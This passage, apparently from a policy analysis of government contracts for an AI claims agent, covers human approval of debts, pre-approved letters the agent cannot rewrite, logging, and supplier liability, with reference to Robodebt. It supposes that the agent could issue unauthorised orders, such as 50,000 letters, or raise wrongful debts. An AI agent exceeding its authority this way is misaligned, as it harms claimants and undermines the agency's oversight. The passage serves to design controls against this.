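The approvals in paragraph 2 would take one official most of a day, at ten minutes for each of the 33 debts. Two more officials could check all 165 suspensions at five minutes each. Paying for these checks seems worthwhile for at least the first few months, while the agency learns how the agent behaves. IMDA also suggests requiring approval for sending communications, but reading 3,300 letters a day would take about seven officials, even at one minute per letter. Approving the standard letters in advance is a reasonable compromise, provided the agent can't rewrite them.

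The supplier may not have the access it needs to restore a payment under paragraph 4, and the agency may not want to grant that access. It would be enough for the supplier to provide a file of affected claims that the agency can load into its own payment system. Correcting a misleading letter requires sending a second one.

Paragraph 6 works only if the other companies cooperate. If the agency hired the collector, it should put a duty to hold referrals in the collector's contract too. Telling a company what the agent may order also helps in a dispute, because the company can't then easily claim it believed an order for 50,000 letters was genuine.

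### Whether existing law is enough

A lawyer might reply that most of this wording is unnecessary because the Australian template already has general duties on fitness for purpose and harm, backed by an indemnity. Public law also makes the agency answerable to claimants, and the tribunal in the Air Canada case applied ordinary rules on negligent statements to a chatbot.

General wording also stays useful for longer. A list of tools written in 2026 could be out of date within a year, while a court can apply "fit for purpose" to an agent that nobody imagined when the contract was signed. A detailed list might even weaken the agency's position, because the supplier could argue that it had no duty to prevent anything the list left out.

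This argument is strong on the sixth gap and fairly strong on who pays for a mistake. It is much weaker on the first three gaps, because general law mostly deals with an action after somebody has suffered. Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example, although it used a simple averaging formula rather than AI. Between 2015 and 2019 the government claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. The law did eventually work, as the government conceded in court that such a debt was unlawful and refunded what people had paid, but this took about four years. At the claims agent's normal rate of 33 debts a day, raising that many wrong debts would take about 36 years.

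To prove under general law that the supplier was negligent, the agency also has to show what the AI agent did and why, which it may not be able to do without a log.

The concern about lists is easier to address, because a drafter can add a sentence saying that the limits don't reduce any of the supplier's other obligations.
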